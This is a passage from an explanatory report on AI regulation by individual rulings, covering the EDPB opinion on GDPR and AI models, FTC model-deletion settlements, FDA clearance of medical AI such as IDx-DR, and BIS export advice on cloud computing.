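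The Irish authority first asked whether a finished model still contains personal data. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, so people cannot use the law to have their details removed. OpenAI had made a related argument to the Italian authority, the Garante, that its model was not a database but strings of numbers used to predict the next word.

The EDPB decided that authorities cannot treat every model trained on personal data as anonymous, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the model's parameters even if no readable record of it exists. Authorities have to assess each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set, and very unlikely that ordinary questions would produce such data, even by accident. For both conditions, authorities must consider every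 method that the company or an outsider might reasonably use.

Some models, such as one trained to imitate a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous. For others, a company can support a claim of anonymity by showing how it limited the personal data it collected and how well the model resisted attempts to extract its training data.

The Munich and London judges in the copyright cases faced much the same technical question as the EDPB when they considered whether a model contains copies of songs or pictures. The EDPB's approach is closer to the Munich court's because it depends on what people can get out of the model, not on how the model stores the information.

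The EDPB also accepted that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and using AI models, provided that the company passes a three-step test:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The EDPB gave building a chatbot to help users as an example.
2. The company must need the personal data for that purpose. If it could reach the same goal with less data or in a less intrusive way, it fails.
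3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's. Authorities should ask what those people could reasonably expect, which depends on such things as whether their posts were public, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether they even knew that the information was online.

A company that might fail the third step can add safeguards, but it gets no credit for doing what the GDPR requires anyway.

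The Irish authority also asked what happens to a model if the company trained it unlawfully. The EDPB thought the earlier breach should not affect later use of the model if it is truly anonymous. Otherwise, the consequences depend on the case, and an authority can choose a proportionate remedy. In an extreme case, it might order the company to delete the model, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done. A business that uses someone else's model should check how the developer trained it, including whether an authority or court has found a breach. The Court of Rome removed the only published finding of that kind about ChatGPT's launch when it annulled the Garante's decision.

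The EDPB's opinion mentions the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data but does not analyse how it applies to training, which is the hardest problem for anyone who trains on the open web. The ban covers data about health, religion, political views and similar matters, with a few exceptions, and the EU Court of Justice has held that a single sensitive item can bring a whole mixed dataset under it. Any large scrape of the web contains such items.

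In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package of changes to digital laws known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, and would add an exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to remove them. In June 2026, ADVANT Nctm still treated the package's outcome as open.

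National authorities are building on the opinion. DLA Piper (2026) reports that France's authority requires an analysis of every model trained on personal data to determine whether people can be re-identified.

### Did the pressure work?

The formal ruling against OpenAI lasted 16 months, but the changes the company made in April 2023 remained in place after it ended. OpenAI never challenged the order that set the nine conditions, and in 2024 it told the Garante that the added safeguards had become part of how the company was organised.

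The Cross-Border Data Forum article takes this as evidence that pressure works without fines, and credits the Garante with getting OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and age verification within weeks. The Garante's file supports a more modest claim. OpenAI already had a privacy policy and had let users opt out of training since launch, at first by writing to customer support. The age check added within weeks relied on whatever date of birth the user entered.

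The clearest gain was for people who had never used ChatGPT, since OpenAI admitted that it had given them no way to object until the Garante intervened. The authorities achieved more on notices and forms than on ChatGPT's false statements about people. OpenAI said that when it could not correct an error, it would block the person's details from appearing in answers, which hides the error without removing it from the model.

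The same author concludes, more convincingly, that the authorities have produced almost no law that has been tested in court. Spain, France, Poland and several German states all looked into ChatGPT after Italy's ban, and the EDPB set up a task force in April 2023. By March 2026 none of them had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. The Irish authority's settlements with Meta and X brought quick results, but they also meant that no judge ruled on its legal position.

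The closest thing to a court test came in May 2025, when Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta's AI training and accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest. The ruling was preliminary and came in urgent proceedings, so it carries less weight than a full judgment.

The lack of settled law matters more to smaller developers than to OpenAI, which knows what the regulators want from it. Smaller developers have to guess from an opinion that leaves most questions to be decided case by case. People who object to the use of their data also have no precedent to rely on.

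Legitimate interest has become the normal legal basis for AI training in Europe. In April 2023, Italy's Garante allowed OpenAI to choose between consent and legitimate interest, and 20 months later the EDPB accepted legitimate interest for developers generally. The authorities would probably have reached this position whichever country had acted first, because the other legal bases fit scraped data so badly. Italy's influence is easier to see in the timing, since the other investigations and the task force followed its ban on ChatGPT within weeks, though no other authority blocked the chatbot.

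Companies now depend heavily on legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI models. Meta and OpenAI have relied on it, and other businesses have built products on their models. If the EU Court of Justice ruled that legitimate interest cannot justify training on scraped data, developers could not solve the problem by adding another notice or form, and they would have no practical way to get consent from everyone in the data. They would have to show that their models are anonymous, retrain them, or persuade legislators to change the GDPR.

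## The US Federal Trade Commission's settlements with AI companies

European authorities won changes to chatbots by enforcing one law that covers almost all personal data. The United States regulates privacy mainly through separate laws for particular kinds of information, such as health records and video rentals. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and polices competition, handles much of what those laws leave out. It has up to five commissioners, and no more than three can be from the same party.

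Section 5 of the FTC Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Neither definition mentions a technology, so the FTC could apply both to AI without a new law from Congress.

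### Why almost every case ends in a settlement

When the FTC has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, its staff draft a complaint and a proposed order. The company can fight the case before an administrative judge or a federal court, but it nearly always signs a consent order instead, a binding settlement in which it admits nothing and gives up judicial review. The FTC usually invites public comments for 30 days before making the order final. If the parties file the settlement in a federal court, a judge has to approve it, but neither side argues against it.

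*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) reviewed 154 of the FTC's privacy complaints and found only six without a settlement. Companies have little to gain from fighting the FTC because Section 5 usually carries no fine for a first violation, litigation is expensive, and a defeat could set a bad precedent. The FTC also avoids cases it might lose. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff "wouldn't bring a close case" to the commissioners. The paper also noted that judges deferred to the FTC's reading of its statute, which gave companies another reason to settle. That reason lost much of its force when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

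Two companies that fought the FTC in court got different results. In 2015, in the case against the hotel group Wyndham, an appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat poor data security as an unfair practice. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order's requirement of reasonable data security was too vague to enforce.

The FTC could write general rules under Section 5, but Congress made the procedure unusually slow. Staff must investigate a whole industry and hold hearings where participants can cross-examine witnesses. Two lawyers quoted by Solove and Hartzog wrote in 2010 that the FTC had not attempted such a rulemaking in 32 years. The agency has since opened some, including a recent one on rental fees.

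### Settlements as a kind of common law

Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy settlements work like common law, the rules judges build up case by case. A consent order formally binds only the company that signs it. But the FTC publishes its complaints and orders together, and staff consult old ones when drafting new ones. Privacy lawyers study every order and warn clients who do similar things. Toby Levin, a former FTC attorney, said the intended audience was "every similarly situated company". Many state consumer protection laws also direct courts to look to the FTC's interpretations.

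The two scholars found that the settlements rarely contradicted each other and that vague standards became more specific over the years. They considered this a good answer to critics who called the FTC's enforcement random.

FTC settlements are less like court rulings when it comes to who can object. In a court case, outsiders can file briefs and a judge has to weigh opposing arguments. FTC investigations are often secret until the settlement is announced, and by then the company has agreed not to challenge it. Solove and Hartzog reply that outsiders can comment before an order becomes final and that commissioners can publish dissents. But outsiders can comment only after the FTC and the company have agreed on terms, and they can't make the FTC prove its case. The terms also reflect what one company was willing to accept, which may not suit its competitors.

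Some criticism came from inside the agency. Rybnicek and Wright (2014), in *Defining Section 5 of the FTC Act*, called the common-law method a failure and asked for formal guidelines. Wright was a commissioner at the time. Their article was about the FTC's powers over competition, not privacy.

### Deleting the model along with the data

The FTC had long required companies to delete personal data they had obtained wrongly, but a company could keep software it had trained on the data. That changed in 2019, when the commissioners ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete both.

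In *Opinion of the Commission* (2019), Commissioner Noah Phillips described how Cambridge Analytica and its partners paid Facebook users a few dollars to take a survey and connect an app to their accounts. The app's makers promised not to collect names or other identifying information, but the app recorded each user's Facebook ID. It also collected the profiles of 50 to 65 million of the users' friends. Aleksandr Kogan, the academic who ran the app, used the survey answers to train an algorithm that predicted personality from Facebook "likes". He then scored the personalities of the friends, who had never taken the survey, so that the firm could match the scores to American voter records.

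In its first order to delete an algorithm, the FTC required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and anything derived from them "in whole or in part", including algorithms and equations. The consultancy had filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint, so the commissioners took the allegations as true and nobody argued against the deletion. The law firm Mintz (2024) calls the order a settlement, but the company never agreed to it. Commissioner Phillips cited Supreme Court decisions that let the FTC frame its orders broadly, and gave no separate reason for including algorithms. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, Alexander Nix, accepted similar terms in consent agreements.

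The FTC then extended the remedy to companies that were still in business:

| Company | What it had to delete | What else it had to do or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Data collected through the Facebook app, and any algorithms derived from them | Stop misrepresenting how it protected personal data |
| Everalbum (2021) | Photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, and models built with users' photos and videos | Get express consent before using facial recognition on users' pictures |
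| WW and Kurbo (2022) | Data collected from children under 13 without parental consent, and any algorithms derived from them | Pay $1.5 million, and keep children's data for no more than a year after they last used the app |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Images collected for its facial recognition system, and algorithms developed from them | Stop using facial recognition for surveillance for five years |

According to the FTC, Everalbum told users of its photo storage app, Ever, that it would apply facial recognition only if they turned it on, then switched it on for nearly everyone outside the EU and three American states. Harvard's JOLT Digest explains that the company used their photos to develop facial recognition software for business customers. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy its "Affected Work Product", a new term for models developed even partly with the data. Commissioner Rohit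 Chopra, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". Earlier settlements had let violators keep technology that got much of its value from improperly obtained data.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, owned Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process encouraged younger children to claim they were over 13. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* points out that the settlement brought model deletion into cases under COPPA, the children's online privacy law, which also allows fines.

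The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid was mainly about how the company had used facial recognition software. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid ran the software in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that it produced thousands of false matches, more often in stores in mostly Black and Asian areas, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. In four years, the FTC had extended the remedy from data obtained by deception to data used carelessly, without a new statute or a contested court ruling.

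Chopra's argument for deletion is persuasive, especially when the FTC can't impose a fine. A company that only has to promise not to mislead people again keeps the product it built by misleading them. But the phrase "in whole or in part" could produce extreme results. These four cases involved fairly narrow systems, whereas a chatbot developer that had wrongly obtained a tiny share of its training data would have to destroy the whole model on a literal reading. It would also have far more reason than Everalbum to take the FTC to court.

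### The order against Rytr

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its settlement with Rytr, which sold an AI writing service with a feature for generating customer reviews and testimonials. The settlement order, approved in December 2024 over two Republican dissents, had barred Rytr from offering any service that generates them, but did not require it to delete a model. When the FTC set the order aside, it had only two commissioners, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

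The majority's legal theories in 2024 were that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive others and that the feature itself was unfair because it could produce large numbers of detailed reviews without regard for accuracy. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Broadband Breakfast quotes the majority's conclusion that the feature's "likely only use" was to help people post fake reviews.

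In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025), Chairman Andrew Ferguson, one of the 2024 dissenters, and Commissioner Mark Meador rejected both theories. They accepted that a supplier can be liable for other people's deception in three situations, and cited an appeals court decision from the early 1960s for each:

1. It writes the misleading marketing material itself.
2. Its product is inherently deceptive.
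3. It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

In its complaint against Rytr, the FTC did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with the tool, or that the company knew of one. It also acknowledged that an honest customer could use the tool for a first draft. On the unfairness claim, the two dissenting commissioners found no evidence of substantial injury and thought the majority had dismissed the tool's benefits without evidence.

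They also cited the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy describes the Rytr decision as the first result of that review.

The 2024 case against Rytr had a serious gap because there was no evidence that a fake review had been published. Ferguson's comparison of Rytr to makers of pencils and typewriters is a less convincing objection, because Rytr's tool, unlike a pencil, can make up the details of a purchase. The two commissioners' claim that the ban burdened innovation adds little, since the ban covered only services for writing reviews, and they inferred the burden mostly from their view that Rytr had broken no law.

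The procedure also supports the critics of settlements. Rytr agreed to the reversal, so the FTC could skip sending it a formal notice and waiting 30 days for its answer. No judge examined the restriction when Rytr agreed to it in 2024 or when the FTC lifted it in 2025.

### What happened to model deletion in 2026

On 30 March 2026 the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas in a case with facts similar to Everalbum's. The FTC alleged that OkCupid had given an outside company nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data, contrary to its privacy policy. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) identifies the recipient as Clarifai, which trained facial recognition models on the photos. Some OkCupid executives had invested in Clarifai.

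The settlement prohibits the two companies from misrepresenting their privacy practices, but requires no payment or deletion. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that it also omits the compliance programme that many earlier privacy orders imposed. The case was the first on privacy under Section 5 since Ferguson became chairman.

Meador said the same day that people regard deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options were "definitely on the table" but that a remedy had to solve the problem. The FTC had also left deletion out of a $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney.

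The head of the consumer protection bureau had given another reason to expect fewer such orders. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) called privacy "often a secondary characteristic" of a product, so that promises about it may matter less to buyers than price. Because a false statement is deceptive under Section 5 only if it matters to consumers, this view would reduce the number of privacy cases that could lead to deletion orders.

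Clarifai deleted the photos anyway and certified this to the FTC on 7 April. It later told Representative Lori Trahan's office that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Trahan, a Democrat, said that the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place". The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and an order against OkCupid could not have bound it directly. But the FTC could have asked for a term like the one in its Rite Aid order, which made the pharmacy chain tell third parties to delete their copies and algorithms. Clarifai did not say how long it had used the models, and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether models derived from them still exist elsewhere.

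The FTC still orders companies to delete data in some cases. In June 2026 it ordered an education technology company to delete data it did not need, after a breach exposed the records of more than 10.1 million students, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). The deletion requirement covers stored records, not models trained on them.

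### Why the remedy was easy to drop

Model deletion survived one change of leadership. The FTC introduced it during Donald Trump's first term and used it more often under Lina Khan, who was chair under President Biden. The Cambridge Analytica and Kurbo votes were both 5–0, so they must have included members of both parties. The absence of model deletion from the OkCupid and Disney settlements is therefore not just a return to an old Republican position. But the FTC never had to defend the remedy in court against a company that opposed it, so later commissioners had no judgment to follow or overturn.

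The European Data Protection Board also accepts model deletion under the GDPR in extreme cases. This suggests that deletion is a fairly natural response to unlawful training, and that the FTC's choice of cases had more effect on how often the remedy was used in the United States than on whether anyone would think of it.

Few people have built anything that depends on the FTC's deletion remedy. Companies that trained models on questionable data gain when the agency stops asking for deletion, while those that have already destroyed their models can't get them back. People whose data went into a model have the most to lose, and Section 5 gives them no right to sue. OkCupid's users could not have used it to demand the deletion that Clarifai eventually carried out voluntarily.

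## The US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medical AI, one device at a time

The FTC usually acts after a product has reached consumers, but companies need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can sell most medical devices that carry more than a low risk. People who propose licensing frontier AI models often cite the FDA as an example. Software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, so the FDA has been ruling on medical AI products one at a time since the 1990s.

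### Two routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes. Class I is for low-risk products such as bandages, class II for moderate-risk ones, and class III for high-risk ones such as heart valves. A class III device normally needs premarket approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

AI devices rarely go through that process. Most go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, one already legally on the American market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company has to supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions.

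A new kind of device has no predicate, so it starts in class III automatically, whatever its risk. The company can file a De Novo request asking the FDA to put the device in class I or II, and the FDA (2022) treats its decision as the device's initial classification. If the FDA grants the request, its order creates a category for that type of device and usually sets conditions, called special controls, that every later device in the category must meet. Competitors can then use the first device as their predicate.

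When the FDA creates a new category of device, its order goes to one company, but the agency later copies the category and its conditions into the Code of Federal Regulations without publishing a draft for comment. In February 2018, for example, it granted a request for software that alerts specialists to suspected strokes on scans. The FDA (2020) added that category to its regulations almost two years later. Most agencies can write a regulation only through rulemaking, but here the text comes from a ruling on one company's request.

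### IDx-DR and the 900 patients

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best when doctors catch it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye exams as often as recommended. IDx, an Iowa company, built software called IDx-DR that looks for the disease in an ordinary doctor's office. A staff member photographs the patient's retinas. Without a doctor reading the images, the software then reports that it has found more than mild retinopathy, that it hasn't, or that the images aren't good enough.

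IDx made its De Novo request on 12 January 2018, and the FDA granted it 89 days later, on 11 April. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) described the company's device as the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Michael Abràmoff, the lead author, founded IDx.

The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took more detailed pictures of the same patients, and expert readers graded them without seeing the software's answers. For 819 people, the researchers could compare the two results:

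| | Experts found more than mild disease | Experts did not |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software did not | 25 | 556 |

The test flagged 173 of the 198 people with the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and was negative for 556 of the 621 people without it, a specificity of 89.5%. Because IDx had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes, the researchers also calculated adjusted figures of 87.2% for sensitivity and 90.7% for specificity. The targets, set in advance, were 85% and 82.5%.

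The software flagged all 16 patients with the most advanced retinopathy. It also compared well with eye specialists examining patients directly, who caught between 33% and 73% of cases in earlier studies. But its sensitivity was only slightly above the 85% target, and the confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. Forty patients had no completed expert grading, and if the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. Black participants made up 47% of the 73 people without a usable result and 28% of the other 819, although the paper reports no significant difference by race.

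The FDA limited IDx-DR to adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to one model of camera. According to the agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, it also set special controls for the whole category. Companies must:

- test the software on patients under realistic conditions, and measure how much the results vary with the operator and the camera;
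- train operators, and test whether the training works;
- document the algorithm and the protection against cyberattacks;
- write a protocol stating how large a software change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness;
- warn users that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that patients still need follow-up care.

IDx had already submitted a training programme, a cybersecurity plan and a protocol for software changes, so the conditions for its competitors closely followed what IDx had done. The special controls include no minimum accuracy requirement, and the 85% and 82.5% targets applied only to IDx's trial.

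### The devices that followed

BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy* reported in 2018 that the decision had opened a 510(k) category with IDx-DR as the predicate. The FDA cleared a competitor, EyeArt, in 2020 and another, AEYE-DS, in November 2022. RegDataLab's *PIB — Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device Class II* also lists later clearances for newer versions of both products. The FDA did not publish the category in its regulations until January 2022, nearly four years after the ruling and after EyeArt had used it.

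The competitors still had to collect their own evidence. Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report three trials of AEYE-DS with more than 1,200 patients in total. But the competitors did not have to argue over whether software should make this diagnosis, and they knew in advance what kind of evidence the FDA would accept.

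Digital Diagnostics, formerly IDx, had an easier time with its own update. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that the FDA cleared the new version in June 2022 by comparing it with version 2.0. The company ran the new software on images from the original trial and measured 87.7% sensitivity and 90.1% specificity. This was a fair way to check that the update had not made the software worse, but it included no new patients.

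### Where the chains of predicates begin

The eye-screening category began with an AI device, but many AI devices have predicates that contain no AI. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023, *The Lancet Digital Health*) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one predicate to the next, so a device could differ substantially from earlier devices in the chain even though each step looked small.

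The pattern had changed little by 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 155 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) that year. These devices relied on 141 main predicates, of which 50, or 35%, had no machine learning. The FDA had authorized 137 of the predicates through 510(k) and the other four through De Novo. Most companies were therefore comparing their product with one that the FDA had cleared because of its similarity to an earlier device.

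Almost all medical AI reaches the American market through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices on the FDA's list up to 2023, of which 668, or 97%, had gone through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the list had grown to 1,614 entries as of its 4 September 2026 update. A year earlier it had 1,451. The FDA warns that the list is not comprehensive.

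### Is similarity enough?

The main safety criticism of substantial equivalence is that it compares a device with another device rather than with what patients need. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, concluded that 510(k) was not generally designed to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose the FDA lets each new device be up to two percentage points less sensitive than its predicate. A category that starts at 87% sensitivity could fall to 77% after five generations. The eye-screening rules allow this on paper because they set no minimum, though IDx-DR's own figures haven't fallen.

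Public evidence about individual devices is often limited. Of the 691 devices in one study, only six had a reported randomised trial, and only 31 came with information about patients' demographics. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a 2026 review of software that measures deposits in the arteries of the heart, notes that clearance does not show that a product has clinical benefit or that two cleared products would agree about the same patient. Marketing can also go beyond the clearance. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs, 2023) compared the advertising for 119 devices with their clearances and found that about one in eight claimed AI abilities that did not match the clearance.

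Defenders of 510(k) reply that AI devices are tested even when their predicates contain no AI. A company that replaces an older method with machine learning has to show that the new one performs at least as well. If a program measures the volume of a heart chamber, for example, the company can check it against specialists' measurements, even if the predicate used simpler software. Special controls add requirements that apply however long the chain of predicates becomes. In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA also advised companies against choosing predicates with unresolved safety problems or design-related recalls. Requiring a full clinical trial for every modest improvement would delay better software, and small companies might never be able to afford one.

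This is a good defence of software that measures things a doctor will check, but a weaker defence of software that makes the diagnosis, because nobody may notice its mistakes. Muehlematter and colleagues found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI parts of devices. This is modest reassurance, because if a program misses a tumour and the patient falls ill a year later, few people would think to report the software.

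### How pre-approved changes became law

Developers can often improve AI software by training it on more data, but a company must file a new 510(k) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* looked at 69 AI products that detect disease or sort urgent cases, and found eight that companies had resubmitted with improvements. The protocol that IDx gave the FDA in 2018 helped the company judge when it had to file again, but did not excuse it from filing.

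In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make to a device, how it will test them, and what results it needs before releasing them. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without asking again. For example, a maker of eye-screening software might plan to support a second camera. The plan would cover that update only if sensitivity on a new set of patients stayed above 85%.

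The FDA published the idea of change control plans for discussion in 2019, when no statute mentioned them, and then tried them out in individual authorisations. In February 2020 it granted a De Novo request for Caption Guidance, software that guides users in moving an ultrasound probe to get usable pictures of the heart. The authorisation included a change control plan. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes FDA policy in this period as having "emerged by precedent".

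In December 2022 Congress amended the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to authorise the plans expressly, so companies no longer have to worry about a court challenge to the FDA's power to waive a new filing. Congress also required a competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one the maker later changed under the plan. Otherwise, changes that no FDA reviewer had examined individually could become the starting point for the next device.

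Congress wrote the FDA's practice on change control plans into the statute, whereas the National Labor Relations Board's exclusion of managers became law largely because Congress left it alone. The FDA issued detailed guidance on the plans in December 2024, and by 2025 about 10% of new AI clearances included one, according to IntuitionLabs. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) added a category of software for measuring medical images to its regulations, and the category's name includes the plan. The category came from a decision about one applicant that the FDA made in February 2023, two months after Congress acted.

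### Generative AI still has no predicate

The FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI by September 2026, according to MedTech Dive. A program like IDx-DR has three possible answers, and a trial can count how often each is right. A chatbot that talks to patients can receive almost any question and answer it in countless ways, so testers can't check every possible exchange.

On 18 August 2026 the agency asked for comments on a discussion paper about this problem. The paper suggests judging risk by how far the software goes, from giving information to acting by itself, and by how much harm a wrong answer could do. It raises the possibility of assessing software somewhat as medical boards assess doctors, with exams and supervised practice. Because many device makers will build on other companies' models, it also suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential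 information with the FDA for device makers to refer to.

The most important question in FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is whether the agency could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards. That would suit software that changes often, but it would move some of the risk to the first patients and depend on companies reporting their own products' failures. The paper states that it is neither policy nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new powers from Congress. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

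The FDA's individual decisions are already ahead of its general policy. It has given breakthrough status to a handful of generative tools, including some that draft reports on chest X-rays. This status brings priority review and closer contact with the agency's reviewers. *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot* (Reuter, 2026) describes a pilot programme called TEMPO, which exempts selected devices from certain premarket requirements while their makers collect data on patients through Medicare. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy over the phone through an AI voice agent. Patients may therefore use generative devices that the FDA has selected for the pilot but has not cleared.

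Many companies are avoiding the question by building administrative tools that need no FDA review. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive. The reluctance makes sense, since the first company pays for a trial without knowing what the FDA will accept, and its competitors can learn from the decision. But IDx's experience suggests that going first has an advantage, since the FDA's conditions for later companies may closely resemble what the first applicant submitted.

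### Why these decisions are hard to reverse

The FDA's AI categories have survived two changes of administration since 2018. Levy Friedman said the agency's treatment of AI software that counts as a device had not changed under President Trump, despite the push to remove regulations that slow AI down. But few people have challenged the agency's decisions in court. Companies that get clearance have no reason to sue, and those that don't can usually collect more data and apply again. If somebody did sue, judges would probably defer to the FDA on whether two devices are equivalent.

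Regulators abroad have taken similar positions on change control plans. In 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the British regulator jointly published principles for these plans. Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, companies also do not need a new assessment for changes that they specified in advance and included in the original assessment.

Of the agencies discussed so far, the FDA comes closest to Arthur's model of increasing returns, because the law lets each cleared device serve as a predicate for later ones, which makes the next clearance easier. Yet no single early device dominates. Only 14 of the 141 predicates in the 2024 study served more than one device that year, because companies can choose among many recent products. The early De Novo rulings matter more for the conditions they set than for the devices they allowed.

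The FDA can still change a category, but loosening one is easier than tightening it. In March 2026 the FDA (2026) moved devices that help detect melanoma, a skin cancer, from class III to class II, almost four years after proposing the change, which their makers had good reason to welcome. If the FDA moved eye-screening software into class III, companies would have to run new trials or withdraw products that clinics already use. The maker of IDx-DR alone reports that more than 1,000 clinics use its product, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and some of their patients might go back to having no eye examination.

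## US export rulings on cloud computing and AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which American technology can leave the country. It enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical knowledge that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. Most exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the purpose.

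An export can also happen inside the United States. If a chip designer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to China. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same material to the colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

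### How BIS rules on one company

A company unsure of the rules can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, a letter in which officials apply the regulations to the facts the company describes. BIS publishes many of these letters without the company's name.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a company that has not asked for a ruling. Under several sections of the regulations, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a customer plans a forbidden use, such as a military one, or if BIS has informed it of an unacceptable risk of such a use. Lawyers therefore call these notices "is informed" letters. An official may give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. The requirement binds only that company, so competitors can keep selling similar products until they get letters of their own. BIS does not normally publish the letters, so outsiders tend to hear of one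 only when the company has to warn its shareholders.

These decisions are harder to challenge in court than those of most agencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the requirements for public comment and the usual grounds for judicial review. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or exceeded its statutory powers, but it cannot challenge a decision just because the agency gave poor reasons, as the managers in *Chenery* could.

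### Three answers about the cloud

In October 2008 someone asked BIS how export regulations applied to companies that rent out computing power over the internet. The head of its information technology division replied on 13 January 2009 that providing computing capacity is not subject to the regulations, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (BIS 2009).

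Under the letter, a provider that sends the customer controlled software or manuals is still exporting them. A provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. Otherwise it does not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

BIS could have answered differently, as another of the enquirer's questions shows. Its regulations already restricted remote use of some computers. Companies could ship these abroad without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. But BIS decided that this condition did not apply to cloud services that spread work over many machines, because nobody could tell which customer was using which one. That was a practical judgment about the technology of 2008, and it may not hold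 for today's large AI customers, which often reserve whole clusters of chips.

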